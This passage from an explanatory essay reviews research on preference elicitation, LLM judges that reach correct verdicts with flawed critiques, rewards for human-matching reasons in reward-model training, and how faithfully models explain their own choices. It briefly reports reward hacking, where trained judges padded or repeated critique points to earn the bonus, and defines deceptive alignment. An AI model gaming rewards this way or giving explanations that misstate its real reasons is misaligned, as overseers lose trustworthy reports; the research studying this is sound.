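In the experiments, each participant made 20 choices about either dilemmas or films. They chose which action was more ethical or understandable, or which film they would rather watch right now. After each choice, two of the three groups in each experiment saw statements about the three dimensions on which the options differed most, relative to the usual range of each dimension. The statements were inferences such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity".

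The wording depended on which option the person chose and how much the options differed. If someone picked a film with far more action than the other, the model inferred that they loved action. So far it had only restated the difference between the films as a taste, and the participant had to decide whether that difference had mattered.

One group could affirm or remove each statement. The method turns their answers on dimension k into an average:

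θ̄ₖ = (1/Tₖ) Σ zₜₖ ūₜₖ

Tₖ is the number of times the participant saw a statement about that dimension, and ūₜₖ is the value attached to the statement on trial t. The response zₜₖ is 1 if the participant affirmed the statement and 0 if they removed it. The other group could change each statement to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The method averaged the values of the levels they picked.

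Suppose "love" is worth 2, "like" is worth 1 and "aren't into" is worth −1. A participant sees four statements about humor, one with "love" and three with "like". If they affirm the first and remove the others, the average is 2/4, or 0.5. If they can instead change the other three to "aren't into", the average is (2 − 3)/4, or −0.25. Removing a statement only withdraws it, so someone who chose a film despite its humor can't express that by pressing "remove".

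The researchers then rescale these averages to the same overall size as the weights estimated from choices alone, and look for the weights θ that minimize

−Σ log σ(sₜ uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where sₜ is 1 if the participant chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalizes large weights. The third pulls the weights toward the participant's feedback, with a strength set by μ. If μ is zero, the feedback has no effect.

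The dilemma experiment had 450 participants and the film experiment had 449, with about 150 in each group. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the participant's other choices and feedback. They also showed participants two profiles, one that used their feedback and one based on their choices alone, and asked which described them better. The table shows what feedback added to the ten named dimensions.

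| Experiment and type of feedback | Accuracy gain with tuned settings | Accuracy gain with live settings | Preference for the profile with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5* | +1.8* | +0.47* |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3* | +1.1 | +0.64* |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07* |
| Films, change the level | +2.6* | +0.5 | +1.37* |

Accuracy gains are in percentage points. The last column uses a six-point scale on which positive numbers favor the profile with feedback, and an asterisk marks a statistically reliable result. The website used the "live" settings during the experiment. The researchers chose the "tuned" settings afterwards, using data from other participants, because the live ones gave the feedback too much influence.

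Feedback can improve predictions with suitable settings, and Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it helped most when the model had few choices to learn from. That is encouraging, because most people provide only a few. But a developer would have to run a pilot study to find suitable settings for each new subject.

### What a person's endorsement proves

Participants saw profiles made with the live settings. They preferred the profile with feedback in all four groups, although those settings reliably improved accuracy in only one. Their preference was strongest for films, where the settings produced no detectable gain. A profile can therefore seem more accurate to the person it describes without being better at predicting what they choose.

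Participants may have recognized their own opinions of their taste in the profile, because it reflected what they had told the system they liked. Those opinions are not necessarily what produced their choices. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would probably have agreed with the statement "You value good knitting" too. Each session also began with five practice trials that taught participants to think in terms of the dimensions. Flattery is a less likely explanation, because every profile sorted the same ten dimensions into the five highest and five lowest, and only their placement could differ.

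Participants also rated the predictions of the model with feedback as more accurate. Pairs on which the two models disagreed were more likely to be chosen for this comparison. These ratings are somewhat better evidence because they concern specific choices. But each participant rated only one prediction from each model, and participants were still making judgments about themselves when they rated a predicted choice.

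People can endorse only the reasons that the system offers them. No statement in the experiment mentioned an option's position on the screen, so nobody could confirm or deny its influence. Agreeing with "You love action intensity" doesn't show that action influenced the choice more than something the system didn't name, such as a favourite actor.

Endorsement is good evidence of what people are willing to stand by. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' standard of deliberate choice, that evidence may matter more than accuracy in predicting quick choices. Someone who removes "You love action intensity" but keeps picking action films may be rejecting a habit. The removal would then make the predictions less accurate but still correctly record what the person wants. The predictions would also become less accurate if the person were wrong about their own taste.

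The experiments can't distinguish these two cases, because participants made all their choices under the same conditions. Researchers could have people choose again with more time, or rate the films after watching them. If people who removed "action intensity" then cared less about action, the removal probably reflected a real preference, but if they enjoyed the action films as much as ever, it probably reflected only what they believed about themselves.

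## Right predictions with the wrong reasons

A language model may correctly predict that the baker will choose A but say the reason is that A is better organized, when the baker chose it for its diagnosis. The correct prediction makes the explanation look more trustworthy, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is right because there are only two responses to choose from.

### How much a correct verdict proves

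Suppose an LLM judge reasons soundly about 40% of pairs and always gets those right. It guesses on the other 60% and is right half the time. Out of 100 pairs, it reaches 40 correct verdicts by sound reasoning and 30 by luck. A correct verdict therefore raises the probability that the judge reasoned soundly from 40% to 40/70, or about 57%.

More generally, if the judge reasons soundly about a share s of questions, and each question has n equally likely answers for a guesser, then

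P(sound reasoning, given a correct answer) = s / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If each question had a thousand possible answers, as many mathematics problems do, guessing on 60 questions would produce only 0.06 correct answers on average. The probability that a correct answer came from sound reasoning would then be over 99%.

The 57% is probably too high for real judges, because a judge that doesn't reason soundly seldom guesses at random. It may favor the longer response, for example. The length-only model described earlier predicted 84% of choices. If the judge used an equally accurate rule on the 60 pairs, it would get about 50 right, and a correct verdict would raise the probability of sound reasoning only from 40% to 44%. People also disagree, so sound reasoning can lead to a different choice from the person's.

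Testing the judge on more pairs doesn't solve the problem. The judge in the example has an outcome accuracy of 70%, but a judge that never reasons soundly would have the same accuracy if it followed a shortcut that works on 70% of pairs.

Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, make a similar argument in words and then measure the effect. They had models solve mathematics problems and judge pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explained their preferences. The models hardly ever reached a correct mathematical answer through an invalid solution, but many of their correct verdicts on the preference pairs came with flawed critiques.

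| Model | Correct verdicts that came with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% |
| RM-R1 (7B), a generative reward model | 44% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 20–30%, which is too low for two of these three models. Incorrect verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. The model correctly picks Response A, but the explanation it generates is that both responses are accurate and A is better structured. The annotator preferred A because B contains historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. Developers who train models on mathematics can avoid lucky answers by removing multiple-choice questions or rewriting them without the options, but they can't do this with preference pairs because the task is to choose between two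 responses.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each critique's main points with the annotators' main points, and counted the critique as flawed if the two had too little in common. To check this method, they labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. The method matched these labels 92% of the time. Without the annotators' comments, Gemini matched them 73% of the time and GPT-4o mini only 27%.

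The check supports the method, but it covered only 49 examples. The method got 45 of them right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 81% to 97%. If it were wrong 8% of the time in each direction, the true rates would be about 21% for Gemini instead of 26%, and about 43% for RM-R1 instead of 44%. Gemini also scored its own critiques, which may have helped it. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but even with errors of this size, correct verdicts would not be good evidence of sound reasons.

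### Scoring a model's list of reasons

Binghai Wang and colleagues, another group at Alibaba, developed rationale consistency to measure how many of the annotators' reasons a model recovers. They took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, divided equally among general conversation, programming, science and technology, and languages other than English. Three annotators had commented on each pair. GPT-5 split their comments into single points, merged duplicates and removed vague or subjective remarks. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4. They read 93 of the resulting lists and judged them faithful to the original comments.

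The model being tested lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second language model compares its reasons with the annotators' and scores each match from 0 to 1. A complaint that B is inaccurate, without saying where, scores 0. Each reason on one list can match only one reason on the other, and the method uses the set of matches with the highest total:

S = the largest possible sum of match scores

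rationale consistency = the average, over all pairs, of S / (number of human reasons).

The one-to-one rule stops a single broad reason from earning credit several times. Suppose the annotators made two points about the bread answers: that B wrongly recommends more yeast, and that B never explains why the loaf sank. The model's first reason is that B overlooks the long rise and recommends yeast, which scores 1 for the first point and 0.75 for the second. Its second reason is that more yeast is unlikely to help, which scores 0.5 for the first point and 0 for the second. If the first reason could count twice, the total would be 1.75. Under the rule, the best total is 1.25, from matching the first reason with the second point and the second reason with the first point. The model therefore recovers 1.25/2, or about 63%, of the human reasons.

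The score measures only how much of the human list a model recovers. A model that adds three false reasons to two good ones gets the same score as one that adds three true reasons missing from the human list. Since a model lists only five reasons, it also can't recover more than five from a human list of seven.

The researchers tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly higher than some models with similar outcome accuracy, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The largest contrast was between o3 and o3-mini. They chose the annotators' preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

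The rankings were similar on 207 pairs of creative writing that different people had annotated, with a correlation of 0.85. Replacing the model that scored the matches also made almost no difference, but two language models could agree with each other and still match reasons differently from people. A score of 0.4 is also hard to judge without a human comparison, because a second group of annotators might recover most of the first group's reasons or only half of them. Developers have since released newer models, so 0.4 may no longer be the highest score.

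### Two models judge an advertisement

One of the paper's examples compares o3 and o3-mini on a request for advertisements. The user wanted "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, with the message of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, and added "count limit 100". Response A offered four slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three labelled options under a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters each. The annotators preferred B, and their comments contained four points:

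1. A leaves out the product's name, and B includes it.
2. A uses hashtags, which are unsuitable for ads.
3. A exceeds 100 characters if the hashtags count, and B stays below the limit.
4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Both models picked B. The reasons from o3-mini included B's mention of the limit in its heading, its appealing emoji and its clear label for each option. None of these matched the annotators' points, so o3-mini scored 0%. The reasons from o3 included A's excessive length, the missing name and B's failure to mention playing in advance. These matched three of the annotators' four points, so o3 scored 75%.

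The example shows that o3-mini accepted B's claim about its length without checking it, which a developer would want to know before relying on o3-mini's judgments. It is less convincing as an example of attribution, because the annotators' fourth point criticizes B, the response they chose, and so can't be a reason for choosing it. That point is still counted as a reason in the score, and it accounts for one of o3's three matches.

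The third point also depends on what "count limit 100" means. The user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words, or whether it applied to each ad or to all of them together. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters with their hashtags, but none does without them, and the four together come to about 65 words. A customer who glanced at B and saw a heading that described the ads as short might have chosen it for the reason o3-mini gave.

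Binghai Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with incorrect reasons "deceptive alignment", but the term usually refers to a model that has other goals and behaves well during training to avoid being changed. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini was hiding a goal.

### Rewarding reasons in training

Developers can train generative reward models by reinforcement learning. The model judges the same pair several times, eight in both of these papers, and training makes the judgments with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict, eight correct judgments all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the differences between their reasons, even if it found the error about yeast in one judgment and only praised the formatting in another.

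Both groups added a reward for reasons. Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply the two rewards:

R = R(reasons) × R(verdict).

The verdict earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward for reasons is their average precision:

R(reasons) = (sum of P(k) over every matching reason) / (number of human reasons),

where k is the reason's place in the model's list and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match a human one. If reasons in places 1 and 3 match, for example, P(1) is 1 and P(3) is 2/3. With four human reasons, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. The same two matches in places 4 and 5 would earn only 0.16, so the model has an incentive to put its best reasons first.

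Zongqi Wang and colleagues add a bonus instead:

R = 1 + λ × R(reasons) if the verdict is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

Here R(reasons) is either 1 or 0, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The model earns the bonus if the F1 score between its main points and the annotators' exceeds 0.5. F1 is an average of the share of the model's points that match the annotators' and the share of the annotators' points that the model recovers. Output in the wrong format earns −1.

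The table compares the rewards when the model lists five reasons, the annotators gave four, every reason counts as a main point, and λ is 0.5.

| Judgment | Verdict only | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no matching reasons | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, matches in places 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Correct, matches in places 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, matches in places 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

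With multiplication, a correct verdict without a matching reason earns no more than a wrong verdict, while with addition it still earns most of the available reward. Neither method rewards good reasons for a wrong verdict. Both groups found that some reward for the verdict was useful. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

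Rewarding reasons improved the choice of response in both papers. Compared with rewarding verdicts alone, the multiplied reward raised the average score on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. The added reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%, based on the scores in the paper's table, although the paper reports the second average as 64.8%. These gains don't show whether multiplying or adding works better, because the papers used different models, data and tests.

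Both groups also used their reward models to train other language models. With the multiplied reward, the trained model scored 69% on creative writing, compared with 62% when the reward model had learned from verdicts alone. The gain on difficult general prompts was only 2 points, about equal to the margin of error. With the added reward, the trained model won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and it wrote shorter responses. The judges in these comparisons were also language models, so they may share some of the reward models' weaknesses.

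Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse in Binghai Wang and colleagues' tests. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, but rose to 0.37 with the multiplied reward. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training, and fell to almost zero when the reward also counted reasons. Checking an answer takes work, and verdict-only training doesn't encourage it because a reason like "B is more detailed" earns the same reward.

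*RightDiff* (2026) found the same decline on pairs from HelpSteer3, and compared ways of combining the rewards.

| Training | Outcome accuracy | Reference reasons recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.5% | 68.3% |
| Verdict only | 75.1% | 54.1% |
| Added reward for reasons | 75.8% | 71.4% |
| The full method, with multiplied rewards | 77.7% | 79.6% |

Verdict-only training improved accuracy by less than a point, while the model recovered far fewer of the reference reasons. The full method did best, but it also included a stricter way of matching reasons, so multiplication may not fully explain its advantage over the added reward. The newer model Qwen3.7-Max wrote the reference reasons for pairs the human annotators agreed on. The last column therefore partly measures agreement with another language model.

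Rewarding reasons gives models something new to exploit. Zongqi Wang and colleagues first rewarded the share of the annotators' points that a critique recovered, and the model learned to write far too many points. They switched to F1, which penalizes extra points, but late in training the model learned to repeat the same point. They then told the scoring model to check for repetition first. The multiplied reward may have a similar weakness, because adding a reason to the end of the list never lowers the list's average precision.

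Human reasons are expensive to collect, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in Zongqi Wang and colleagues' training set had them. For the other pairs, they trained a second model to predict the reward a critique would have earned, and kept retraining it as the critiques changed. In a smaller experiment, this worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. Rewarding reasons on some pairs and only verdicts on the rest worked worse than rewarding only verdicts on every pair.

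### What the annotators' comments can establish

The main objection to these methods is that they show only that a model can match the reasons annotators gave in their comments, which may not be why they chose a response. Some people in Wu's experiment defended a response they had rejected, and the reasons PRISM participants gave followed their impressions more than the features of the text.

Binghai Wang and colleagues prepare the comments in a way that makes attribution even harder. They combine three annotators' comments into one list, which may not reflect any one annotator's reasons for choosing. They also instruct GPT-5 to keep only problems that a writer could fix. From a baker's comments, GPT-5 would keep "B recommends more yeast" but drop "A was kind about my ruined loaf", even if the baker chose A for its kindness. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator preferred a response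 about Margaret Thatcher "because it's less subjective", and GPT-5 removed that sentence as a subjective evaluation.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues' scoring prompt can discard even more, because if an annotator identifies a fatal error, only that error counts. A judge that names the yeast mistake and two other important differences then gets one match out of three, which gives it an F1 of exactly 0.5 and no bonus. That may be a sensible way to teach a judge what matters most, but it would misrepresent a baker who chose A for several reasons.

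The best reply is that many of these comments are useful whether or not they explain the choice. Anyone can check a response for an invented fact or an ignored word limit. If three experts noticed such an error and the judge didn't, the judge missed something important, even if each expert was wrong about why they preferred one response. In the check on 49 critiques, the researchers usually judged a critique correct when it matched the annotators' comments, which gives this reply some support.

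HelpSteer3 annotators also had to justify their preferences. Binghai Wang and colleagues argue that this makes people evaluate responses more carefully. If so, the reasons annotators look for may influence their choices, which is less likely when people are asked why only after choosing. But annotators who evaluate more carefully would also be a poor guide to people who simply press a button, as Arena voters do.

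The reply succeeds if the aim is to train a better judge, but neither it nor the training gains show that the judge is better at attribution. The multiplied reward improved scores by 9.1 and 6.3 percentage points on JudgeBench, one of the two benchmarks Binghai Wang and colleagues used. Each JudgeBench question has one verifiably correct answer, so the higher scores reflect better judging, but they don't measure attribution because there is no person whose reasons the model could have learned.

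The rise in rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.37 is closer to evidence of better attribution. But the training and test comments came from the same dataset, so the model may have learned what HelpSteer3 annotators tend to write about. On creative writing, which had different annotators, the score rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. The model was also prompted in training to predict which response "human expert annotators" would favor, rather than which one a particular person would.

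A better test would use two people who chose the same response for different reasons. Suppose one baker chose A for its diagnosis and another for its list. A model could be given some of each baker's earlier choices and have to match each reason to the right baker. A model that wrote the same review for both would fail, even if the review covered every point either baker made.

A rationale can match the annotators' comments and still have no influence on the verdict. *Judging the Justification* objects to reference explanations partly because a match doesn't establish that the reasons support the verdict. Its method checks whether a rationale is valid and consistent with its verdict, without using a human explanation. When several judgments reach the same correct verdict, training favors the ones with better justifications. This costs less than collecting human comments, but it gives up the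 only direct evidence these methods have of what people said mattered to them.

*R-Align* (2026) compares models' rationales with reference judgments, so the same objection applies. Even when a rationale is valid and clearly supports the verdict, the model may have written it to defend a decision it made on other grounds.

### Does a model's explanation match its own decision?

A judge's rationale explains the baker's choice only if the judge decided for the same reason as the baker and the rationale describes that reason correctly. Researchers can test the second condition without data on human choices, by comparing a model's explanations of its decisions with the pattern in those decisions.

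In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave language models choices between two made-up options. In one version the options were drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute. The model picked one and said which attribute had mattered most. Other versions used the same design for policies and software.

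The researchers used 400 problems to fit a linear formula like the Bradley–Terry model's. They treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the deciding one. An attribute's contribution is its weight times the difference between the options, so the deciding attribute isn't always the one with the largest weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If the chosen drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, their contributions are 1.5 and 2, so safety decides the choice. A model that named efficacy would have identified the attribute it generally weights most, but not the one that decided this choice.

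The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems, across four models each run with and without extended reasoning. The models' stated deciding attribute matched the formula's in 61.0% of cases. Asking the models separately to rate how decisive each attribute was gave almost the same result, 61.3%.

The gap between 80% and 61% doesn't directly measure a lack of self-knowledge, because random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options but only 25% of the time with four attributes. The second score also couldn't be much higher than 80%, because when the formula predicts the wrong option, its deciding attribute favors an option the model rejected, and the model is unlikely to name that attribute as its reason.

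However, 25% is too low a baseline for a model that merely gives plausible reasons. Such a model would name an attribute on which its chosen option was better, and often there are only one or two of these. If the levels were drawn evenly, the option with more advantages would have one advantage in 24% of problems, two in 60% and three in 16%. Picking one of them at random would find the deciding attribute about 59% of the time. This falls to about 48% after allowing for the choices that the formula gets wrong, though it would be somewhat higher if models often chose the option with fewer advantages. The reported 61% is therefore only modestly better than a plausible guess.

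Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. Models named a different attribute 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the deciding attribute was closest to the next one, and 11% of the time in the quarter where it was furthest ahead. When two attributes are that close, the question of which one mattered most may not have a good answer.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the options. In 314 cases where the model and the formula named different attributes, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the formula named changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the one the model named changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore better than the model's explanation at identifying what the choice depended on. The explanations weren't arbitrary, though, since the attribute they named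 still mattered in over a third of cases. The models also almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

Extended reasoning improved the match for three of the four models in every version of the task, but worsened it for the fourth, Ministral. These tests used small models and tidy tables of attributes. Explanations of real responses may be worse, because a text has many more features that could decide the choice, and a model may not mention some of them.

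### Training a model with known preferences

Fitting a formula to a model's choices leaves the true weights uncertain. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) avoided some of this uncertainty by making up preferences and training models on them. They assigned each of 100 characters random weights on five attributes and trained a model to choose as that character would. For example, the model might choose washing machines for Gregor Samsa, with one weight on noise and another on price. The training examples showed the correct choices but never stated the weights. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't describe them correctly just by using common sense about what people want from a washing machine.

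The researchers then compared three sets of weights for each character: the target weights they had made up, the behavioral weights they inferred from the model's choices, and the weights the model reported when asked. The correlation between behavioral and target weights measures how well the model learned to choose. The correlation between reported and behavioral weights measures what they call faithfulness. It uses the behavioral weights rather than the target weights because a model that learned the wrong preferences should still report the ones it acts on.

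| Qwen3-32B | Behavioral and target weights | Reported and behavioral weights |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point, the model already chose well but described its preferences poorly. Its descriptions later became much more accurate, although the researchers never trained it to describe anything. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate in the same way. For two of them, the reported weights tended to run opposite to the weights inferred from their choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

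A report can be accurate without coming from the process that produced the choice. Atkinson and colleagues call a report "grounded" if it does come from that process, and reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. They tested for grounding by estimating how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared 32 models that gave faithful reports with 32 that didn't. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the faithful group and 0.08 in the other, on a scale where 1 means the same parts contributed in the same proportions.

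The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their normal behavior. This supports the idea that their choices and reports used some of the same internal information.

The two groups overlapped, so low similarity doesn't show that a particular model's report is false. A faithful model with low similarity might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences accurately but through a different process from the one that produces its choices. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same possibility about people who correctly report what influenced them.
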